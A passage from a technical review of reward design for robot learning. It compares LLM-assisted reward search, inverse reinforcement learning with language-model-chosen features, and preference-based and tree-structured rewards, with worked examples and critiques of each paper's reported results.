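The system then converts the correlations into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to exp(c/0.25), where c is the correlation. This formula strongly favors the highest correlation. A term's final score is the average of its share from the model and its share from the correlations. The system selects up to five terms, with a small bonus for ones it has seldom used, and uses their scores as their weights.

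The table applies this to the cup, using invented correlations and omitting MLREF's smoothing between rounds. MLREF calls for terms that reward good behavior, so the spill penalty becomes a reward for the water kept in the cup.

| Term | Model's share | Correlation with deliveries | Share from correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Water kept | 0.40 | −0.3 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
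| Low effort | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The weight on keeping water in the cup has halved. The negative correlation is plausible, because an untrained arm that never lifts the cup never spills water. As the arm learns to carry cups, it delivers more and spills more. The formula treats this term as the least useful of the three, but it may be what the arm's training needs next, because large spills ruin a delivery.

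Correlation can also give a term too much credit. Many terms rise alongside performance during training, whether or not they caused the improvement. Sometimes better performance raises the term, as when a reward for the cup being near the shelf rises because the arm has learned to deliver cups. The lag does not rule this out, since two smooth, rising curves correlate at almost any short lag, and MLREF keeps the best of 11. If two terms measure nearly the same thing, both get full credit even when either would do alone. By contrast, a collision penalty that the robot always avoids has a flat curve and no correlation, though removing it might lead to collisions.

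An engineer can find out whether a term helps by removing it and training again with several random seeds. This is a much better test than the correlation, but it takes many more training runs, while the correlation can be calculated from existing logs.

### What MLREF achieved

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. They ran MLREF three times per task and kept the best reward. This took 81 training runs in total, compared with 80 for each of the other two systems. They then trained five new policies on each system's final reward.

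Liu and colleagues group seven of the tasks as locomotion, although three of them involve robot hands or arms. On Gao and colleagues' scale, MLREF averaged 3.29 on these tasks, RF-Agent 2.63 and Eureka 2.14. MLREF had the best mean on four of the seven.

Most of its lead comes from one task, in which an arm opens a cabinet. MLREF scored 0.997 out of a possible 1 there, and RF-Agent 0.701. That is a real improvement, but the scale magnifies it enormously. The human-written reward scored only 0.11 on this task and the sparse reward 0.04, so the scale divides every gain by 0.07, and MLREF's result becomes 13.7. Without the cabinet, the averages are 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. (In Gao and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka survives the same adjustment, at 1.34 to 1.19.)

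The other ten tasks involve two robot hands. MLREF averaged 0.708 on them, 6.6 per cent above Eureka's 0.664, but it had the best mean on only two. One was lifting a pot-sized object, where MLREF scored 0.930 and Eureka 0.569. Without that task, MLREF's lead shrinks from 0.044 to about 0.009. The results suggest that MLREF sometimes solves a task that the other systems don't, and does about as well or slightly worse on most tasks.

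Liu and colleagues also report that MLREF improved more steadily from round to round. But each point on its curve is the best of nine training runs, which hides some of the bad runs.

They then tested the system with parts removed, using three tasks: making a four-legged robot run, stacking blocks and opening a bottle. Each figure is a percentage of the full system's score, averaged over the three tasks.

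| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| No pool: the model writes a whole program each round | 73.2% |
| No correlations: the model selects terms and sets weights alone | 63.9% |
| No reflection before writing or revising terms | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.9% |

Changing the language model reduced performance more than removing any part of the method did. With GPT-4o, the score for opening the bottle fell from 0.987 to 0.041.

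The 63.9 per cent is weaker evidence for the correlation method than it looks. Without correlations, the system kept 94 per cent of its score on running and 84 per cent on the bottle task, but only 14 per cent on stacking blocks. The full system's stacking score was 0.313 with a standard deviation of 0.244, so a few lucky policies could account for much of the difference. The correlations may still be useful despite their flaws, since even a rough guide to which terms matter can be better than none.

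### Letting the model change only the weights

*SUN* gives the language model less freedom once training begins. GPT-5.5 first writes a task program, an ordered list of stages built from ten ready-made operations, such as reaching a point or lining up two axes. The system turns each requirement into a reward term and a test of whether the robot has met it. A planner then tries the program in simulation, and the system accepts it only if at least one run passes a separate success check and no run is wrongly marked as a success.

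After that, the terms are fixed. GPT-5.5 can still change their weights and how far the learned policy may depart from an earlier policy that imitates the planner's successful runs. The robot receives reward for progress only when it beats its previous best in the current stage, so it cannot collect extra reward by moving a cup back and forth.

Testing the terms first catches mistakes that are easy to miss in code. Of 45 attempts to write a program, 29 passed immediately and GPT-5.5 repaired another 14. Its most common errors were pointing an axis the wrong way and confusing parallel with perpendicular.

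On nine manipulation tasks, *SUN* succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts and Eureka in 13 per cent, both using GPT-5.5. Eureka also used almost four times as much computing. But the fixed terms alone do not explain the gap, because the robot never succeeded when it learned from *SUN*'s reward without the imitation policy. It often turned its gripper to the right angle while moving away from the target, because some terms dominated others even though the system had checked and bounded each one.

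A fairer test of the reward is to keep the imitation policy but replace the terms with a sparse reward. Success then falls to 36 per cent, so the terms helped a great deal once the robot had a reasonable starting point.

### Succeeding without following the instruction

Most of these searches favor whatever raises the task metric. Liu and colleagues even tell their model not to assume that behavior should be smooth, stable or human-like. This may help a search find unusual solutions, but the person who wrote the instruction may not want them.

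Lee and colleagues tested how often this matters on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They trained three policies per task and ran Eureka with the same designer, GPT-5, and the same computing budget as their own system. They measured success with each benchmark's own check. To measure alignment, meaning how closely the robot followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate each of five videos per policy four times, from 1 to 5, and then rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1.

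| Reward designer | ManiSkill: alignment, success | HumanoidBench: alignment, success |
|---|---|---|
| RDA, their system | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.47, slightly above 0.42 |
| Benchmark developers | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.08 |

Alignment and success mostly coincided on the short tabletop tasks but diverged on the whole-body tasks. When the instruction was to walk up to a package and push it to a target while keeping contact, the humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package. The benchmark counted this as a success, and Eureka's term statistics did not distinguish throwing from pushing.

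In RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into stages and writes reward terms for them. After training, it uses images from several runs and the logged terms to score each stage as a success, partial success or failure. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises the wording of a stage and the code to fix what went wrong.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the box with its torso. The images showed it leaning on the box, and the logged hand-contact term was only 0.14 to 0.25 out of 1 as the push began. GPT-5 rewrote the stage to require both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so leaning earned almost nothing. Over the whole search, alignment on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka reached 0.28.

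Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package and charger tasks. Starting each round from the previous best policy raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the video analysis raised it to 0.82. Splitting the task into stages raised alignment only slightly, to 0.84, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

The gain in alignment is large, but the comparison favors RDA. RDA selects rewards using one OpenAI model's ratings of how well the robot followed the instruction, and a second OpenAI model judges the results. Lee and colleagues used a different model as the judge to reduce this bias, but they did not report checking its ratings against people's. They also wrote the HumanoidBench instructions themselves, so the low alignment scores for the benchmark developers' rewards partly reflect requirements the developers never saw. In the journal version, Lee and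 colleagues note that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks, and they present alignment as their main contribution.

Watching videos does not reveal every fault in a reward. In the printed program for the package task, success gives 8 points once and ends the run, while the other terms together give up to 1.1 points at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used, a robot that gets 0.5 points per step by standing beside the package has an expected return of about 25, so finishing the task would lower its return.

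A run they printed for this task fits that pattern. The package stopped close to the target and stayed there for nearly 190 steps until time ran out, and it never earned the success bonus. The term names in the log differ from those in the printed program, so the run may come from a slightly different version. GPT-5 blamed the failure on imprecise placement and chose to revise the hand-contact stage instead. Comparing the return from finishing with the return from waiting, as Knox and colleagues did for parked cars, would have exposed the problem before training.

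## Fitting weights to demonstrations

In the package-pushing task, GPT-5 chose sensible terms but weighted them so that waiting beside the package earned more reward than delivering it. Language models can identify much of what matters in a task, such as keeping a full cup level, but balancing the terms requires arithmetic over whole runs. Several methods therefore use a language model to name the features and write code to measure them, then set the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

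A demonstration shows a robot what to do but not why. If someone guides the arm around a laptop, they might want it to avoid the laptop or to stay close to the person at the table. Limiting the reward to a short list of named features reduces the number of possible explanations for the path.

Other methods divide the work differently. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the whole reward program from expert trajectories, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits the weights to people's choices between trajectories.

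### The maximum-entropy update

The standard way to fit the weights comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let F_i(τ) be the total of feature i over a trajectory τ, such as all the water lost on one trip. With weights w_i and no discounting, the trajectory's return is Σ w_i F_i(τ). The method assumes that demonstrators tend to choose trajectories with high returns but sometimes choose worse ones:

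P(τ) = exp(Σ w_i F_i(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory whose return is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration,

log P(τ) = Σ w_i F_i(τ) − log Z

Suppose the algorithm raises w_i slightly. The first part changes in proportion to F_i(τ), the feature's total in the demonstration. The second part, log Z, changes in proportion to the average total over all trajectories, counting each by its probability under the current weights. The gradient is the difference between the two:

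gradient for w_i = average F_i in demonstrations − average F_i under the current weights

In robotics, the second average usually comes from running a policy trained on the current weights. The algorithm raises a weight when its feature's total is higher, on average, in the demonstrations than in the policy's runs, and lowers it when the total is lower. It then retrains the policy and compares again. Penalties have negative values, so a higher spill total is closer to zero and means less water on the floor.

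*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the log-likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. At the maximum, the policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the demonstrator's real reward is a weighted sum of the same features, matching totals guarantee that the policy gets the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the real weights are. This does not guarantee that the fitted weights are the real ones, since several weightings can fit the same demonstrations. The guarantee on return also fails if the demonstrator cared about something the features leave out.

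Many distributions over trajectories would match the totals. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, the most spread out, so it adds no preferences that the totals don't require. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the weights as the multipliers that enforce the match. They work much like the multiplier that limited BRUCE's energy use, except that the target comes from the demonstrations rather than from an engineer.

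Ziebart and colleagues used the method to predict the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, from over 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described routes with 22 features, covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. On trips left out of the fitting, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72 per cent for a model that chose the fastest route. The weights were unusually easy to read because the team could convert them all to seconds, whereas robot features rarely share a unit. Each extra road segment, for example, counted against a route as much as 1.4 extra seconds of driving.

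### One update for the cup

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) adapts this update for complex simulated robots. It rescales the gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, takes a step, and then rescales the weights the same way.

Suppose the arm's three terms start with equal weights and the step size is 0.3. The totals below are invented and use rescaled units, so they don't match the earlier tables.

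| Term | Demonstrations | Policy | Gradient | Rescaled gradient | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.370 |
| Spill | −1 | −5 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.481 |
| Effort | −20 | −12 | −8 | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.148 |

Adding 0.3 times the rescaled gradient to the old weights gives 0.333, 0.433 and 0.133. Dividing these by their sum, 0.9, gives the new weights.

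The demonstrator spills less than the policy but uses more effort to do so. Fitting the weights to the demonstrations makes a unit of spill count 3.25 times as much as a unit of effort, where previously the two counted the same. With the old weights, the demonstrations had a return of −3.67 and the policy's trips −2.33, so the demonstrator ranked below the policy. With the new weights, the returns are 0.26 and −0.48, so the demonstrator correctly ranks above the policy.

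The weights support few conclusions beyond that. The weight on progress had a zero gradient and rose only because of the final rescaling. The low weight on effort doesn't mean the demonstrator is indifferent to effort, since carrying a cup steadily may take more torque.

The weights also depend heavily on the step size. Chen and colleagues used 1.0 in their experiments, which here would give weights of 0.25, 0.5 and −0.25. The negative weight would reward the arm for using torque. The algorithm rescales every gradient to the same size, so its steps don't shrink as the policy gets closer to the demonstrations. It stops after five updates, and the weights may not have settled by then.

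### How ELEMENTAL works

ELEMENTAL has three phases. In the first, GPT-4o receives a description of the task, the simulator's code for the robot's state, and pictures of a demonstration. For walking and running, one image shows the robot's successive positions overlaid. For manipulation, where this would be cluttered, experts pick four key frames. GPT-4o then writes a Python function that returns a list of named features. If the code doesn't run, the system sends GPT-4o the error message, up to three times.

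In the second phase, the system does the following five times: it trains a policy for 500 steps, compares the policy's feature totals with those of the demonstrations, and updates the weights. As printed, the algorithm updates the weights once more after the final policy is trained, so the final weights differ slightly from the ones used to train that policy.

In the third phase, GPT-4o receives the average value of each feature in the demonstrations and under the policy, along with the fitted weights. It can rescale, rewrite, add or discard features, and the system then refits the weights. The whole process runs for three rounds without human help.

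Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator, with five demonstrations per task, and ran Eureka with the same language model. In the table, higher scores are better, and the correlations measure how closely each reward tracked the benchmark's own reward.

| Task | Score: Eureka, ELEMENTAL | Gain | Correlation: Eureka, ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 215.91, 233.92 | 8% | 0.77, 0.99 |
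| Balancing a ball | 454.18, 464.40 | 2% | −0.53, 0.85 |
| Flying a quadcopter | −0.22, −0.30 | −36% | 0.96, 0.89 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.21, 0.36 | 71% | 0.93, 0.98 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 6.88, 8.49 | 23% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Humanoid | 3.78, 4.70 | 24% | 0.59, 0.98 |
| ANYmal | −4.24, −0.83 | 80% | −0.86, 0.97 |
| Allegro hand | 11.12, 22.97 | 107% | 0.34, 0.58 |
| Shadow hand | 0.00, 2.71 | counted as 100% | 0.00, 0.31 |

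The average gain is 42.3 per cent. On the Shadow hand, none of Eureka's six attempts produced a program that ran, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a gain of 100 per cent. Without that task, the average is 35 per cent. Every score is the best of three runs, so the scores don't show how often each system fails.

In this comparison, ELEMENTAL had demonstrations to learn from and Eureka did not. The demonstrations came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so a reward good enough to produce them already existed. If that was the benchmark's own reward, as seems likely, the high correlations partly reflect ELEMENTAL recovering the reward behind the demonstrations. That is still worth showing, but people's demonstrations would be less consistent. ELEMENTAL also took longer, averaging 168 minutes per task compared with 68 for Eureka.

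Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also used demonstrations, so it is a better comparison for judging GPT-4o's features. It scored 0.88 on the ant task and no more than 0.01 on the cabinet and the two hands. Chen and colleagues also found that about 80 per cent of GPT-4o's first feature functions ran, compared with less than half of its first complete rewards for Eureka. Both results support using another method to set the weights.

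### Which parts of ELEMENTAL helped

Removing the third phase lowered the score on all nine tasks, and on the Allegro hand it fell from 22.97 to 0.02. Removing it presumably also gave GPT-4o fewer attempts at writing features, so the loss of feedback may explain only part of the drop. The Allegro score also fell to 0.04 without rescaled weights and to 13.39 without rescaled gradients.

The evidence that the pictures help is mixed. Without them, the score on the Shadow hand fell from 2.71 to 0.03, but with pictures of random behavior it was 2.33. On the pole task, the system scored higher with the random pictures (269.46) than with the real ones (233.92). Differences between runs could explain much of this. Chen and colleagues published averages over the three runs only for the ant task, where the version without pictures averaged 7.03 and the full system 6.80.

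ELEMENTAL also tested whether GPT-4o had merely memorized IsaacGym's published rewards, using three altered versions of the ant task. One reversed the order of the state measurements, one reduced gravity, and one had the ant run backward. The paper reports that ELEMENTAL generalized 41.3 per cent better than Eureka, but that average includes the original task. Over the three altered tasks alone, the gain is 47 per cent.

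Eureka's best score fell from 6.88 to 5.96 when the measurements were in reverse order, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of memorization. Its average fell only from 4.44 to 4.11, with standard deviations above 2, so the evidence for memorization is weak.

### Reading the fitted weights

Chen and colleagues reported the features and weights from an experiment in which a humanoid had to run as fast as possible. GPT-4o first proposed forward speed, uprightness and heading as features. Their fitted weights were 0.693, −0.107 and −0.201, so the reward penalized the humanoid for staying upright and facing the right way.

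The update rule explains the negative signs. The demonstrator leaned slightly as it ran, with an average uprightness of 0.94, while the slower policy averaged 0.99, so the algorithm lowered the weight on uprightness. But the policy was also falling early, lasting an average of 691 out of 1,000 steps, so penalizing uprightness was unlikely to help. GPT-4o also misread the signs, and suggested that the negative weight on heading might mean the reward overemphasized it.

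In the next round, GPT-4o multiplied the forward-speed feature by ten. The feature's weight fell to 0.549, but its average contribution per step rose from about 0.28 to 2.77. The weight on uprightness became positive, at 0.253, and runs lengthened to 932 steps. GPT-4o also added a feature for sideways speed, meant as a penalty. But the demonstrator moved sideways faster than the policy, so the update rule pushed that weight toward rewarding sideways movement.

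Chen and colleagues conclude that the final weights match human intuition because speed matters most and stability less. This is fair as a rough ranking, but the sign and size of each weight depend as much on the policy and the scaling as on the demonstrator's priorities.

Weights near zero are also ambiguous. ELEMENTAL's instructions to GPT-4o suggest that a feature with such a weight may be unimportant and that the model could discard it. But Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that the demonstrator may not have been paying attention to the feature. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup level might pass a laptop at a different distance each time, even though they want the robot to stay well away from it.

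A number β_i represents attention to feature i and multiplies w_i in the probability formula. If β_i is zero, every value of w_i fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help determine w_i.

Their system therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It judges how much variation is a lot by simulating policies that do and don't optimize each feature, and it uses a language model to focus on features people are likely to care about. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random requests or passively collected demonstrations.

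### Using language to choose features

ELEMENTAL's features come from a general description of the task, but two people may want the same task done differently. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) infers what a person cares about from differences in their behavior. For example, someone throwing away a can might walk straight over a shirt but detour around a drill, and the instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4 suggests possible reasons, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If no reason stands out, the system asks the person. GPT-4 then selects the objects that matter, and the robot learns a policy from an image that marks only those objects.

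This approach beat earlier methods significantly on four of nine simulated tasks. Twelve participants found that stating a preference in words took much less effort than picking the relevant features from a list. A real Spot robot learned to avoid a laptop after seeing only demonstrations that avoided a drill. But the system learns a policy directly, so it has no reward weights to inspect.

Later that year, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined language models with maximum-entropy fitting in a system called ALGAE. The system starts with one feature, distance to the goal. It fits the weight, plans the best trajectory under the resulting reward, and gives GPT-4o this trajectory alongside a demonstration. GPT-4o proposes one feature that could explain the difference and writes code for it. The system then refits the weights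 and repeats the process until the two trajectories are close enough.

In a simulation of a robot arm carrying a coffee cup, ALGAE had to discover one of four missing features. The scores in the table come from tests with new goal positions and range from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best possible one. In the other method, GPT-4o chose both the features and the weights without seeing demonstrations.

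| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o alone tended to include many irrelevant features. But ALGAE had an advantage in deciding when to stop, because it compared trajectories using the true features, which a robot in a home would not have.

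*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which adds, broadens and removes features in response to spoken-style corrections, whereas ALGAE can only add them. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and drop a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. It then fits the weights to demonstrations. In grid-based navigation tests, ALGAE scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Across simulated and real-robot tests, FLEX earned consistently higher rewards than methods limited to one kind of edit.

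### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the state as 19 numbers, covering the position and rotation of a robot's gripper and the positions of a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant, rather than writing features. This list of marks is the mask.

A neural network then learns the reward from demonstrations and instructions. Besides fitting the demonstrations, training penalizes the network for reacting to irrelevant numbers:

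total loss = demonstration loss + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The system calculates the second part, the penalty, by adding random noise to one irrelevant number at a time. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but a mistake in the mask would then remove information the network needs. With the penalty, the network can still use a wrongly masked number if it helps enough in fitting the demonstrations.

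Hwang and colleagues tested this on an arm delivering a coffee mug. Simulated people could prefer more of, prefer less of, or be indifferent to each of five properties, such as closeness to the laptop. Excluding indifference to all five, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. A network that received the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as their method to reach similar accuracy. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o.

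Real instructions are often vaguer than these. For commands such as "Stay away" or just "Table", GPT-5 guessed the full instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and was correct 76.4 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o used these guesses to make the masks, 71 per cent of the numbers it marked were relevant, up from 53 per cent without the guesses but below the 79 per cent for clear instructions. It found 88 per cent of the relevant numbers, down from 91 per cent.

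Hwang and colleagues then applied the networks to 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real robot arm. The networks had to choose the best recorded trajectory for preferences they had not seen. The gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 45 per cent smaller with GPT-4o's masks than without masks.

An engineer can easily check the mask and, if it leaves out the laptop's position, correct it before training. The reward is less readable than ELEMENTAL's because it has no separate terms or weights. An engineer can see that the laptop's position is supposed to matter, but not how much extra distance the arm would travel to avoid it.

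## Learning a separate score for each human criterion

Guiding a robot arm through a good trip takes some skill, but almost anyone can watch videos of two trips and say which went better. Preference learning fits a score to these choices. A choice reveals even less about a person's reasons than a demonstration does, so several methods have people say what they are judging, or restrict the learned score to a form that people can read.

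### From comparisons to a score

Most of these methods rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) be the total score of trajectory A. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations with only two trajectories to choose from. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 higher, it is 73 per cent.

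Training adjusts the score to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

loss = −Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(other))

The sum covers every comparison. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's score changes nothing, because only differences between scores enter the formula, but the overall scale of the weights does matter here. With the cup-carrying arm's original weights and no discounting, the gentle trip has a return of 85 and the brisk one 50, so the model would predict that practically everyone prefers the gentle trip. Dividing all the weights by 35 lowers the predicted share to 73 per cent.

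Suppose ten people compare these two trips. The brisk trip takes half as long but spills 15 millilitres. The table shows invented answers to three questions and the score difference that best fits the answers to each.

| Question | Choose gentle | Choose brisk | Gentle score minus brisk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 6 | 4 | +0.41 |
| Which is faster? | 1 | 9 | −2.20 |
| Which spills less? | 9 | 1 | +2.20 |

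People largely agree about speed and spilling but disagree about which matters more. The overall question reduces this to a difference of 0.41, which two nearly identical trips could also produce if people were mostly guessing.

### Freeform Preference Learning

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask annotators about each criterion separately. An annotator watches two complete runs side by side, names preference axes such as speed or carefulness, and picks the better run on each axis. The system discards an answer if the annotator calls the runs equal on that axis.

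One neural network learns all the scores. It starts from Qwen 3.5 VL 4B, a pretrained model that handles images and text, and receives the camera images along with a question asking for the score on a named axis. It gives a score at each sampled moment, based on everything up to that point, and the sum is the run's score on that axis. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the axis wording, l, added:

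loss = −Σ log σ(R(preferred, l) − R(other, l))

The sum now covers every judgement on every axis. Because the network takes the wording as input, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same, so annotators don't have to agree on a vocabulary.

Torne and colleagues keep the scores for each axis separate, whereas a conventional method would weight them and add them up. They score every recorded run on each axis and rescale each axis's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with each run's scores included in the policy's instructions. The policy learns from clumsy runs what a low smoothness score looks like. When the robot is in use, the user asks for high scores.

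For the cup, a user could request a speed score of 2 and a spill score of 2, or accept slower movement by lowering the speed score to 0. Users can therefore change the trade-off after training, whereas a weight would normally fix it in advance. But the policy may behave unpredictably if nobody has recorded anything close to the requested combination, and users still have to find suitable scores.

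### What the six tasks showed

In four of the tasks, a real Franka arm had to put a cube into a chosen bowl, fold a pair of shorts, move toast to a plate with a spatula, and set a table. The results table gives success rates from 20 attempts per method and task. "Imitating successes" means copying the original demonstrations and successful runs. The single-preference method learned from an overall judgement.

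| Task | Imitating successes | Single preference | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Plate the toast | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Fold the shorts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cube into chosen bowl | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 0.75 and 0.37. The abstract attributes it to all six tasks, but it is the average over the four real ones. The cube task also favors the new method, because users could not tell the other policies which of the three bowls to use, and those policies performed roughly at chance. Without that task, the gain is still large, at about 33 points.

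The single-preference method in the table received about as many labels as the freeform method, so extra judgements alone can't explain the gap. The exception was the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. On the toast task, an annotator might have to choose between a run that used the spatula but dropped the toast and one that plated it with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. An overall preference between them isn't very informative.

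The simulated results are more mixed. In object rearrangement, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. It succeeded in 0.84 ± 0.09 of attempts when trained with freeform preferences and 0.79 ± 0.06 when trained with the same number of labels from single preferences. Each figure is a mean and standard error over three training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

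The other simulated task gives clearer evidence that separate scores are useful. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recorded runs were fast only for the left-hand peg. The policy trained with separate scores for speed and peg combined the two, with an average time to success of 253, compared with 392 for a policy trained on single preferences with the same number of labels. When the goal switched to the left-hand peg, the policy with separate scores succeeded every time. The single-preference policy reached the left-hand peg in 96 per cent of attempts, perhaps because asking for a low score reversed its choice of peg, but it was still slow.

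Torne and colleagues also tried averaging the axis scores and giving more weight to high-scoring runs during imitation. This did much worse in simulation, succeeding in 18% of object-rearrangement attempts. But this method also changed how the policy learned, so the result doesn't show that averaging the scores was the problem.

### How much people can read from the axes

On the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of runs and made over 1,477 judgements, about five per pair, under 41 labels. Many of the labels were synonyms. The paper groups them into six topics, while the policy used five axes. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each accounted for about a fifth of the mentions.

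Annotators produced labels 1.85 times as fast as with single preferences, because they could make several judgements after watching one pair of videos. A pair with five judgements would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single preference.

Annotators couldn't always choose their own wording, because the researchers fixed the axes in advance for the table and cube tasks. They list the shorts task as fixed too, but elsewhere they describe its annotators changing their own criteria as the robot improved, from whether a fold happened at all to wrinkles and alignment.

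The evidence that the learned scores are more interpretable is a qualitative look at one representative run of table setting. The scores on a selection of axes changed around the moments when the robot placed the plates, cup and cutlery. The single-preference score jumped near the end, when the robot hadn't completed any major step. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the scores line up with events, or whether people could use them to find a fault. An engineer can read the label "carefulness" but can't inspect a formula behind it, and the network may be measuring something else that tends to accompany careful runs.

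In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues have people teach the robot individual features directly. Torne and colleagues note that the method then combines these features into a single reward. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, a person could move the arm steadily away from it, so that each position should score lower than the one before. This isolates one property far better than comparing whole runs, in which speed, path and spilling all vary at once. It is also harder for the person, who has to know which feature is missing and think of a movement that shows it.

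### Rewards learned as decision trees

A decision tree makes the learned rule itself readable. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) sort every state and action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the cup's tilt is at least 20 degrees. Each path ends at a leaf with a fixed reward. The reward function is still a weighted sum, because each leaf acts as a feature that equals 1 when the state and action reach it and 0 otherwise, and the leaf's reward is the weight.

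The algorithm first estimates a score for each whole trajectory from people's comparisons, using a model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. It then spreads that score evenly over the trajectory's steps, because the comparisons don't identify which steps were responsible for it. A leaf's reward is the average score of the steps that fall into it.

Suppose two cup trips take 100 steps each. Trip A has a score of 100, or 1 per step, and trip B has a score of 0. The cup tilts past 20 degrees for 10 steps of trip A and 30 steps of trip B. The two leaves get these rewards:

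tilted: (10 × 1 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.25

upright: (90 × 1 + 70 × 0) / 160 = 0.56

The algorithm grows the tree by trying each feature and threshold and keeping the test that makes the scores of the steps within each leaf most similar. It then prunes the tree, balancing accuracy on people's comparisons against the number of leaves.

An engineer reads the learned tree from the top down. With comparisons from 62 people, the method learned useful rewards for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but it failed on a maze and a driving task. The cause of the driving failure was visible in the tree, which correctly gave its highest reward for reaching the goal but also penalized leaving a narrow corridor and, within it, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, and most of the successful recorded runs had driven straight ahead, so the method learned to reward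 staying in the corridor as if that were part of the task.

### What trees cost in performance

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks. Both learned from 1,000 comparisons that a program generated from a known reward. The researchers measured each method's loss as a share of the performance gap between a random policy and one using the known reward. In the median run, trees lost 12 per cent when flying in formation, 4 per cent when chasing another aircraft and 5 per cent when landing. Neural networks lost at most 1.4 per cent. The algorithm chose each test in these trees by how many comparisons it corrected. Trees built with an older rule, which grouped steps with similar scores, lost 28 per cent in formation flying.

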